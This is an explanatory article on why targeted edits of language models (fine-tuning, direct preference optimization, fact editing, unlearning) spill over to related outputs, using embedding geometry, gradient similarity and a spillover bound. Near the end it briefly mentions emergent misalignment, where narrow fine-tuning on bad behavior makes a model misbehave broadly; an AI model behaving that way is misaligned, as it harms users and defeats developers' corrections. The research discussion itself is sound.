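# How Embedding Geometry Spreads a Targeted Edit of a Language Model to Related Outputs

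## How language models represent words and facts, and what a targeted edit is

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained language models to prefer the answer "No" over "Never". The training often made "Yes" much more likely.

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after a given text. The computation depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. A developer who finds one fault in a finished model, such as an overused word or a wrong fact, usually wants to correct it without changing anything else. A targeted edit is a change to the weights intended to alter only one word, fact, topic or behavior. Spread is any change in the model's other outputs, whether or not the editor wanted it. Spread is hard to avoid because a model stores words and facts as overlapping vectors rather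 than as separate entries, so changing one tends to affect its neighbors.

### From a token to a probability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The soup is too", the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table called the input embedding matrix. Typical vocabularies have 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and typical vectors have 768 to 8,192 numbers (Guha, 2026, *Representational Capacity*). Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Both parts add their results to the vector. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The hidden state for "too" starts as little more than the embedding of that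 token, and by the last layer it represents what should follow "The soup is too".

Every token in the vocabulary also has an output vector, its unembedding, which stays the same whatever the prompt. The inner product of the last hidden state with a token's unembedding (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) is the token's raw score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $h$ for the last hidden state and $w_t$ for the unembedding of token $t$:

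$$z_t = h \cdot w_t, \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the last hidden state were (1, 0.5), and the unembeddings were (2, 1) for "hot", (2, −1) for "cold" and (−1, 0) for "violin". The logits would be 2.5, 1.5 and −1, and softmax would give "hot" 72 percent, "cold" 26 percent and "violin" 2 percent. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a token's probability can fall even when its logit stays the same.

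A model produces facts in the same way. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model that completes it correctly produces a last hidden state that has a large inner product with the unembedding of "Paris". The model computes this hidden state with the weights of the layers between the embedding and the unembedding, rather than looking the sentence up in a table, and it uses the same weights for every other prompt.

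Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). In the toy example, "hot" and "cold" have a cosine of 0.6 despite their opposite meanings, while "hot" and "violin" have a cosine of −0.89. Logits depend on length, so doubling the unembedding of "hot" would double its logit without changing its cosines.

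### Features and superposition

In the toy example, each property has its own number. The first represents whether a word is about temperature, and the second represents which end of the scale it belongs to. Real models rarely have a separate number for each property, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of hidden states that represent a recognizable property and usually combine many of the numbers.

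In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used a simple method to find such directions among the input embeddings. For kindness, they took ten pairs of opposites like "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length, and averaged them. A word's kindness score is the cosine between its vector and that average. They did this for 28 scales in Google's Gemma 3 models. For 301 words, the scores correlated with survey respondents' ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale.

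A three-dimensional space can hold only three mutually perpendicular directions. A fourth must lean toward at least one of the others, so a vector along one of those two also has a smaller component along the other. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which makes some of them overlap in this way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model has to fit more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, into at most a few thousand dimensions.

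The overlap that crowding forces on a model is smaller than one might expect. Among $\nu$ vectors in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of size

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

or more, which is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when the vectors far outnumber the dimensions. For 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions the figure is about 0.015. Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps between unembeddings in four families of open models and found that their average square did shrink roughly as $1/m$. Crowding by itself, then, need not make unrelated words interfere much.

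The larger overlaps come from what the model has learned. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, many pairs of the 28 directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others fell between 0.1 and 0.3. The pattern followed human associations. For example, people who call a thing soft also tend to call it kind. To test whether the overlaps affect the model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's embedding along one direction and asked the model about another. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of directions, this side effect grew in line with their cosine, and it averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. The relation was somewhat weaker in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Because the experiment changed the embeddings without any training, it is evidence about the geometry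 and only indirect evidence about editing methods.

### Why opposites lie close together

Next-token training adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable, without any instruction about meaning. Both "hot" and "cold" follow "The soup is too", "The bath water was" and thousands of similar openings. Each time one of them appears, training pulls its unembedding a little toward the hidden state for that context. Over a whole corpus, the unembeddings of the two words are pulled toward similar hidden states, so they end up near each other.

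*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It uses a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, with a 1 if the word ever follows the context and a 0 otherwise. Under the paper's assumptions, training arranges the word vectors along the main patterns of variation in that table (after centering each column), so words with similar rows get similar vectors. A small example uses sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is…". The strongest pattern separates plants from animals, the next separates mammals from other animals, and the model learns the stronger patterns first. The theory treats hidden states as freely adjustable and assumes at least as many dimensions as words, but large models have fewer dimensions than words. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024)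 nevertheless reports similar behavior in a small trained model, where word vectors clustered by grammatical category and contexts with similar continuations got similar hidden states.

None of this places the embeddings of opposites far apart. "Hot" and "cold" share a topic and a part of speech, and they can appear in most of the same sentences. Their embeddings differ along only a few directions, and cosine similarity sums over all directions, so it stays high.

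Older word vectors, which gave each word a single vector computed from the words that appear near it, had the same problem. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbors of "expensive" in GloVe, a popular set of such vectors. They include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The nearest neighbor of "east" is "west". The paper's remedy, counter-fitting, pushes known antonyms apart until they are at least perpendicular, pulls known synonyms together, and otherwise tries to preserve each word's distances to its old neighbors. This raised the vectors' correlation with human judgments of similarity from 0.41 to 0.58. The correction also spread to word pairs it had not targeted. In a second set of vectors, it repaired eight of the worst misjudged pairs, five of which, including "cat" and "lion",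 were on neither the synonym list nor the antonym list.

For modern language models the evidence is more mixed. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, sorted the token embeddings of 11 older, small models into clusters and reported cosines of 0.65 to 0.75 for antonyms in the same cluster and 0.40 to 0.50 for antonyms in different ones. However, pairs within a cluster are close by construction, and in BERT, one of the 11 models, two arbitrary tokens already have an average cosine of 0.42. A cosine means little without this baseline, which varies widely between models. In many of the models that Guha examined, unrelated tokens have cosines near zero. In the others, most of which use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the average cosine between tokens ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

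Diera and Scherp (2026) ran a better test in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, using 1,000 word pairs for each of several relations from the lexical database WordNet. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, cosine similarity barely distinguished antonyms from synonyms. But the hidden states of all the pairs converged toward near-identity, so this result does not show that antonyms are especially close. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for informative directions in the hidden states. On Llama it recognized antonym pairs with up to 98 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for synonyms. The hidden states therefore contain easily readable information that "hot" and "cold" are opposites, but it lies along particular directions that have little effect on an overall similarity score.

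Synonyms have similar vectors less reliably than the usual account implies. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), language models did poorly at synonymy once the test left out pairs that share a root word, and a simple baseline with one fixed vector per word beat all three language models at antonymy. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, but words can share contexts for reasons other than similar meaning.

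### Three families of targeted edit

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples of the behavior a developer wants. In preference training, a type of fine-tuning, each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), used in the "No" and "Never" example, widens the gap between the log probabilities of the two answers.

Direct fact editing does not require training on many examples. A method such as ROME instead computes a change to the weights of a chosen feed-forward layer so that the model associates one subject with a new attribute.

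Unlearning aims to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. The developer trains or edits the model to do badly on a forget set covering that knowledge, and usually to maintain its performance on a retain set of other material.

### Wanted generalization and spillover

Suppose an editor changes one fact in a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. (Researchers often test with false facts because the model cannot have learned the new answer before the edit.) The model should give the new answer however a user words the question. It should also apply the consequences, such as placing the tower in Italy and leaving it out of a list of sights in Paris. These changes are wanted generalization, and without them the edit has changed little more than the response to one string of words. The model should still give the same height for the tower and the same name for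 the company that built it, and it should still place the Louvre in Paris. A change in any of those answers is spillover, the part of the spread that the editor did not want.

Whether an edit should change a related output depends on meaning, and the vectors do not mark which outputs should change. The model uses its hidden states for "Eiffel Tower" to answer both a reworded question about the tower's location and a question about its height, so an edit that alters those states can change both answers. Sometimes the editor would also have trouble deciding which outputs should change. A developer who trains a model to use "delve" less often presumably wants "Delve" and "delves" to become rarer too. The vectors for such variants tend to lie close together, and Guha found "cat", "Cat" and "cats" in one tight cluster. Whether "explore" should also become rarer depends on what the developer disliked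 about "delve".

### Near in which sense

Two words can be near each other in their input embeddings, in the hidden states they produce, in their unembeddings, or in their gradients, which are the weight changes that training on each word would make. Words that are near by one of these measures may not be near by another, so saying that an edit spreads to whatever is near its target is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

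In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared the input embeddings and unembeddings of three models that keep the two separate. They listed each token's ten nearest neighbors in both matrices. On average, the two lists shared 37 percent of their entries in Qwen3-8B, 46 percent in a version of OLMo-1B and 61 percent in Pythia-2.8B. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) describes late-layer hidden states that have high cosine similarity but lead to different next-token predictions. Experiments that intervened on those hidden states confirmed that they determine the output. A small difference in angle can change the predictions substantially if it lies along a direction to which the unembeddings are sensitive.

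Some representations are close more because of shared spelling than shared meaning. Across nine models, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found more overlap in neuron activity between two meanings of one word, such as a river bank and a savings bank, than between two different words with the same meaning. They also used ROME to edit what a model predicts for one meaning of a word. Edits that avoided the neurons tied to the word's form disturbed the other meaning slightly less (0.540 against 0.519 on their measure of selectivity).

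Gradient similarity is the cosine between the weight changes that training on each of two outputs would produce. Of the measures of similarity, it is the closest to what an edit by training does. Razin and colleagues tried to predict which training examples would lower the probability of the answer they were supposed to favor. The number of text edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this, and neither did the inner product of the two answers' last hidden states. A score they derived from the equations of training, which combines the hidden states at every position in both answers, ranked groups of examples in exactly the right order.

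## Why one gradient step changes outputs it was not aimed at

Most training works by gradient descent. At each step, software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on the current examples. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because all the model's outputs depend on the same weights, the step also changes its outputs on other examples. For a small step, a short calculation predicts the size and direction of each change.

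### The first-order rule

Let $f(x)$ be one output of the model for an input $x$, such as the logit of "Paris" after a certain prompt. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is a list with one number per weight, the rate at which $f(x)$ changes as that weight changes. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta$, then

$$\text{change in } f(x) \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta$$

The error shrinks with the square of the step's length, so it hardly matters for small steps. The shortest step that raises $f(x)$ by $\varepsilon$ runs along the gradient: $\Delta = \varepsilon \, \nabla f(x) / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$. Applying the same step to another input $x'$ gives

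$$\text{change in } f(x') \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}$$

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) derive this rule and use it to define two inputs as similar for a network to the extent that training on one moves the output for the other. The fraction is not symmetric. If $x'$ has a much longer gradient than $x$, an edit to $x$ moves $f(x')$ much more than a same-sized edit to $x'$ moves $f(x)$. Dividing by the product of the two gradient lengths instead gives gradient similarity, which is symmetric.

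In a linear model with two weights, $f(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input. Suppose a developer wants to raise the output for (1, 0) by 1. The shortest step that does this adds 1 to $\theta_1$ and leaves $\theta_2$ unchanged. It also raises the output for (0.8, 0.6) by 0.8, lowers the output for (−0.8, 0.6) by 0.8, and doesn't change the output for (0, 1).

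Adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 4/3 from the second would still raise the target output by 1 and would leave the output for (0.8, 0.6) unchanged, but it would lower the output for (0, 1) by 1.33 and the output for (−0.8, 0.6) by 1.6. A model with billions of weights has far more ways to change a target output while leaving related outputs alone. But ordinary gradient descent does not search for them, because the loss covers only the training examples.

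The shortest step that makes an edit leaves every other output unchanged only if their gradients are all perpendicular to the target's. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes this ideal as a table of gradient inner products between problems, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Language models rarely come close to this ideal.

### From one output to a whole vocabulary

A language model produces a logit for every token, and softmax makes the tokens compete. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the first-order rule to this case. After one step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ with correct token $y$, the log probabilities on another prompt $x'$ change by

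$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The last factor, $\mathcal{G}$, is the prediction error, or the model's current probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's. In the earlier toy example, the model gave "hot" 72 percent, "cold" 26 percent and "violin" 2 percent after "The soup is too". Training it to answer "cold" pushes the logit of "cold" up with a strength of 0.74, and pushes the logits of "hot" and "violin" down with strengths of 0.72 and 0.02.

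The middle factor, $\mathcal{K}$, carries this push over to the other prompt. It is a table of inner products between the gradient of each logit on $x'$ and the gradient of each logit on $x$. The first factor, $\mathcal{A}$, turns changes in logits into changes in log probability by subtracting their average, weighted by the current probabilities. A token whose logit rises by less than that average therefore becomes less likely.

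With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\mathcal{K}$ has 2.5 billion entries for a single pair of positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses only the first token of each response and still needs an approximation to avoid running out of GPU memory. Substitutes that need less memory, such as the similarity of hidden states, are therefore attractive.

### Why close hidden states do not settle the result

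Hidden states do enter the gradient inner product, but only as one of two factors. Consider a single weight matrix $W$ that receives a vector $a$ and produces $u = Wa$. Let $b$ be the backward signal, which lists how much the final output $f$ would change per unit of change in each entry of $u$. The weight in row $j$ and column $i$ multiplies $a_i$ and adds the result to $u_j$, so its gradient is $b_j a_i$. For two inputs, the inner product of the gradients over the whole matrix is

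$$\sum_{i,j} (b_j a_i)(b'_j a'_i) = (a \cdot a')(b \cdot b')$$

The first factor measures how similar the incoming hidden states are. The second measures how similarly the two outputs respond to changes in what the layer produces. If the hidden states have a cosine of 0.9 and the backward signals have a cosine of 0.1, the gradient similarity for this matrix is only 0.09. If the backward signals instead have a cosine of −0.5, the gradient similarity is −0.45, and an edit that raises one output through this matrix lowers the other.

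The inner product for the whole model is the sum of the contributions from all its weight matrices. A language model applies each matrix at every token position, so each contribution is a sum over pairs of positions, one from each text. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the last hidden states alone did not predict which training examples would backfire, while a score that used every position predicted them.

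At the unembedding, the incoming vector is the last hidden state and the backward signal is the prediction error. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses this to compute the output layer's part of the gradient without running backpropagation through the rest of the model. In the soup example, training on "hot" and on "cold" involves the same hidden state, so the incoming vectors have a cosine of 1. The prediction errors have a cosine of almost −1, so the two examples would change the unembeddings in nearly opposite ways.

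Hidden states can also be too similar to distinguish contexts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits $\mathcal{K}$ into a part from the unembedding, which depends only on the similarity of hidden states, and a part from the layers below. Hidden states from different samples had an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B, with a minimum of 0.247, and an average of 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with much more variation. Tomihari proves that if the inner products between hidden states are never negative, the unembedding part raises the trained token more than any other token in every context. Through that part alone, training a model to write "delve" in one sentence would make "delve" more likely in practically every sentence, so any sensitivity to context has to come from the layers below.

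The same holds at the input layer, where a word has the same embedding wherever it appears. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) compares the gradients for the embedding of "not" across four sentences that each contain the word once. The gradients were similar among sentences that used "not" as a negation, but had low similarity to the gradient from a sentence that used it differently.

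### A lower bound on spillover

The first-order rule describes one step on one example. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, an undated manuscript that cites work from 2026) proves a result about a whole fine-tuning run. The run starts from a pretrained model and applies gradient descent on the squared error until the model fits new target outputs for a small set of $m$ examples. Spillover is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a separate evaluation population of inputs, whose outputs the developer did not mean to change.

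The gradients at the $m$ examples span a small subspace of all possible weight changes. If each output is a single number, the subspace has at most $m$ dimensions, even if the model has billions of weights. Some directions in it may affect the evaluation outputs strongly and others weakly. Tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$, measures the weakest effect:

$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ (\nabla f(x) \cdot v)^2 \right]$$

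The minimum runs over unit vectors $v$ in the subspace, and the average runs over the evaluation population. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every direction that fine-tuning can use also changes some of the evaluation outputs.

Let $r$ be the list of gaps between the model's original outputs and the new targets, and let $\sigma$ be the most that a weight change of length 1 can shift the fine-tuning outputs, taken together. Under conditions on how smoothly the model responds to its weights, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

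$$\text{spillover} \;\geq\; c \left( \frac{\gamma \, \lVert r \rVert}{\sigma} \right)^2$$

for some positive constant $c$. Larger edits and greater overlap both raise the minimum.

For a linear model, the proof takes three steps. Fitting the new targets means shifting the fine-tuning outputs by $r$, and a weight change of length 1 shifts them by at most $\sigma$, so the total weight change must have length at least $\lVert r \rVert / \sigma$. Each step of gradient descent is a combination of the gradients at the fine-tuning examples. In a linear model those gradients never change, so the total weight change stays in the subspace they span. By the definition of $\gamma$, a weight change of length $L$ in that subspace produces an average squared change of at least $\gamma^2 L^2$ in the evaluation outputs. Together, these steps give the bound with $c = 1/2$.

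We can check the bound on the two-weight model. The single fine-tuning example is (1, 0), with $\lVert r \rVert = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the evaluation population is the other three inputs in equal shares, $\gamma^2$ is the average of 0.64, 0 and 0.64, or about 0.43. The bound is half of that, about 0.21, which equals the actual spillover.

In a nonlinear model, the gradients change as the weights change, so the total weight change can leave the original subspace. The evaluation outputs also no longer change in exact proportion to the weight change. Awasthi and colleagues show that both errors shrink faster than the main effect as the edit gets smaller. The bound therefore still holds for a small enough edit, but with a smaller constant.

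### Why staying close to the original weights does not prevent it

A developer who worries about side effects may use a low learning rate, stop training early, or penalize distance from the original weights. All of these keep the weight change small, but the theorem still applies because it already assumes a small change. Its proof for the linear case is about the smallest change that fits the new targets.

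How far the weights move is also a poor guide to how far the outputs move. Multiplying every input in the two-weight model by 100 turns the target into (100, 0). A step of 0.01 in the first weight, a hundredth of the original step, then raises the target output by 1 and the output for (80, 60) by 0.8, the same as before.

A strong penalty reduces spillover if it stops the edit partway. In the original example, halving the step raises the target by 0.5 and its neighbor by 0.4, but the neighbor still moves 0.8 times as far as the target. To lower that ratio, the developer has to change the step's direction. The step that left the output for (0.8, 0.6) unchanged had a length of 1.67, compared with 1 for the ordinary step, so a narrower edit can require moving the weights further.

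### Experiments on small models

To test the theory, Awasthi and colleagues built two artificial populations of inputs, A and B. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. They pretrained small models on 5,000 examples from both populations, labeled by a randomly initialized network. They then shifted the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the models on those examples, and measured how much the outputs on 1,000 examples from B changed. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

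In the first experiment, the inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the experimenters varied how many of the six directions A and B shared. This also raised or lowered the tangent-space overlap that they computed from the pretrained models' gradients. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B was as follows:

| Model | No shared directions | All six shared |
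|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| One attention layer with a small feed-forward network | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Spillover rose about 60-fold in the linear model and 24-fold in the attention model. Between these extremes, it also closely followed the computed overlap. A two-layer network showed the same trend.

A second experiment tested whether distance between inputs could explain spillover instead. Both populations had the same center, but the experimenters spread B out more and more widely, so that its members lay farther from the fine-tuning examples on average. Spillover rose as B spread out, whereas it should have fallen if edits mainly affected nearby inputs.

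This result rules out straight-line distance as a general predictor, but it is weaker evidence against other measures of input similarity. Spreading B out makes its inputs longer without changing how varied their directions are. In a linear model, a longer input has a larger gradient, so any weight change affects its output more. The first experiment is arguably better evidence against distance. Because both populations are centered on zero, the average squared distance between their members is the same however many directions they share, yet spillover changed enormously. A measure that took account of direction would have predicted that spillover well, since in a linear model the gradient is the input.

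Awasthi and colleagues also added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. When they fine-tuned the attention model on 100 examples with this penalty, the weights moved much less, but spillover remained large where overlap was large.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover language models as they are usually trained. It assumes squared error, while language models normally train on the log probability of the correct token. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates can leave the subspace that the gradients span. The experiments did use Adam, and the pattern held. The bound also weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because overlap depends on the least responsive direction in the subspace, and every added example can introduce a less responsive one.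 If even one direction has no effect on the evaluation population, the bound falls to zero, although the edit may still cause a great deal of spillover along the others.

The assumption of small weight changes has some support in language models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the table of gradient inner products while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on financial sentiment analysis. At ordinary learning rates, the table's cosine similarity to its starting state stayed at about 0.998 to 0.999 for up to 50 epochs. But this similarity can stay high even if a few entries change a lot, and those entries might be the ones that matter for a particular edit.

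Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning does not always stay close to its linear approximation. They prove, again for squared error, that penalizing movement away from the starting weights keeps it closer. A developer might add this penalty to prevent spillover, but it brings the model closer to the conditions under which the theorem guarantees some spillover.

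Awasthi and colleagues offer their result as a plausible explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly more broadly. They did not test language models, and they say that confirming the explanation would take a more detailed study of real fine-tuning.

Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the average squared change over a population. In the two-weight model, the three evaluation outputs changed by 0.8, 0 and −0.8. The average squared change would have been the same if one output had changed by 1.13 and the other two had not changed. The bound therefore does not show which outputs change or in which direction. An edit that relocates the Eiffel Tower could change the model's answer about the tower's height while the average change over thousands of other prompts remained tiny. The average also combines spillover with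 wanted generalization. If the population includes the question of which country the tower is in, a correct switch to Italy adds to the average just as an error would.

Predicting how the edit changes a particular output requires the inner product of that output's gradient with the edit. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data to test how well gradient-based scores identify the training examples behind a model's output. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant to the output, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

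## Why training against one word can raise its opposite

Preference training widens the gap between the probabilities of a preferred answer and a rejected one, but both probabilities can fall in the process. Other answers must then become more likely, sometimes including the opposite of the preferred answer.

### How direct preference optimization works

For a training example in direct preference optimization (DPO), let $x$ be the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference model. At each step, the software computes how far the gap between the two answers has widened since then:

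$$M = \left[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\right] - \left[\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta M)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. It falls as $M$ grows. Its gradient pushes up the log probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected answer with equal strength. Both pushes weaken as $M$ grows.

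The loss depends only on a difference, so it can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, if the preferred answer drops from 50 percent to 10 percent while the rejected one drops from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the ratio between them rises from 5 to 100 and the loss falls. Razin and colleagues call this drop in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

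Earlier researchers blamed these falls on limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of the answers, or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues found the same falls with a single prompt and one-token answers, even in an 8-billion-parameter model and even without that fine-tuning.

### Which way the hidden state moves

When both answers are single tokens, the model predicts them from the same last hidden state $h$. The log probability of a token is its logit minus a normalizing term that is the same for every token, so the normalizing terms cancel in the difference:

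$$\log p(y^+) - \log p(y^-) = h \cdot (w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$$

The gradient with respect to $h$ is therefore $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If training could move the hidden state freely, a step of size $\eta$ would change the logit of any token $t$ by

$$\Delta z_t = \eta \; w_t \cdot (w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$$

Every token in the vocabulary gains or loses according to its alignment with that difference, whether or not it appears in the training example.

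Suppose unembeddings had two axes, polarity (from negative to positive) and short-answer form (how typical the word is as a one-word reply). "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along (−1, 1) − (−2, 0) = (1, 1). With $\eta = 1$, the results are:

| Token | Logit change | Probability before | Probability after |
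|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Never | −2 | 0.02 | 0.0015 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by $e$ raised to the logit change, then divided by the sum of these products, 1.81. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 42.5 to 314, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" is now more probable than "No".

"Never" is so negative that moving away from it means moving toward the positive end. The logit of "No" falls on polarity as much as it rises on short-answer form, while the logit of "Yes" rises on both. In general, the logit of "No" changes by its own squared length minus its inner product with "Never". Here that is 2 − 2 = 0, but it would have been 2 if the two unembeddings were perpendicular. The damage comes from the closeness of "No" and "Never". "Yes" doesn't need to be close to either, and in this example it is perpendicular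 to "No".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Part of the training push on the preferred token is downward. This downward part grows with the inner product of the preferred and dispreferred tokens' unembeddings, and with how closely their difference vector aligns with the unembeddings of other tokens that are already likely. In the models they tested, the part of the difference vector perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding was longer than the part along it for every pair of words, so unrelated or opposite words can gain substantial probability.

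The example leaves out that training also changes the unembeddings. It adds a multiple of $h$ to the unembedding of "No" and subtracts the same multiple from that of "Never", which raises "No" directly. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stays fixed, the preferred token can never become less likely in this one-prompt setting. Displacement therefore depends on whether the push through the hidden state or the push through the unembeddings is stronger. With the toy numbers, the push through the unembeddings would be about 18 times as strong if the hidden state and unembeddings moved at the same rate. Tripling the length of the unembeddings and dividing the hidden state by three would leave every probability unchanged, but would make the push through the hidden state about 4.6 times as strong as the push through the unembeddings.

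The theory can't determine which push is stronger in a real model, because it treats each hidden state as a free parameter that training adjusts directly. A real model computes its hidden states using lower-layer weights that all prompts share. Training those weights may move a hidden state faster or slower than the theory assumes, and may not move it exactly along the difference.

### Training on a single prompt

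For the experiment with "No" and "Never", Razin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, each asking whether the model would make a given statement. They first fine-tuned three models on one-word answers to these prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of words and dropped any run in which the loss ever rose. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. Many tokens have one version with a leading space and one without, and the table does not distinguish between them.

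| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Similar words that gained | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes, yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes, yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, Yes | none |
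| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

When the preferred and rejected words were opposites, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, which is harmless. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the preferred and rejected words were similar, as the theory predicts.

The effect looks less dramatic when the results are followed step by step. In OLMo-1B, after 5 steps the opposite answer, "Yes", had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, "Yes" had dropped out of the top three, and the model had returned to the intended answer in a different spelling, "no" with a leading space, which had gained 0.90.

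In the other two models, opposites gained only occasionally. After 5 steps in Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the top three gainers in two of ten runs and "Yeah" in one. In Llama-3-8B, "No" and "Never" were each among the top three in one of five stable runs. "No" in Gemma and "Sure" in Llama ended the 100 steps about 0.85 higher than they started, so the falls shown in the table were temporary.

Two variations tested how general the result is. With IPO, a preference loss with a different formula, "Yes" gained 0.50 in OLMo-1B by step 25 in all ten runs, before "no" took over again. Without the initial fine-tuning, OLMo-1B no longer shifted toward "Yes", but Gemma-2B did so more often, in seven of ten runs, by an average of 0.40. The opposite of a preferred word can rise sharply, but whether it does depends on the model, its earlier training and when the developer stops.

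### From single words to whole answers

For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues predict displacement with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the last-layer hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

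The first term estimates how much pushing down the rejected answer also pushes down the preferred one, and the second estimates how much the preferred answer gains from its own upward push. If $H^+$ is (3, 1) and $H^-$ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4, which predicts displacement. If $H^-$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4.

The score simplifies the earlier rule for gradients at the output layer. Razin and colleagues found that the inner products of prediction errors were positive for more than 69 percent of position pairs on average, and they set all of these inner products to 1.

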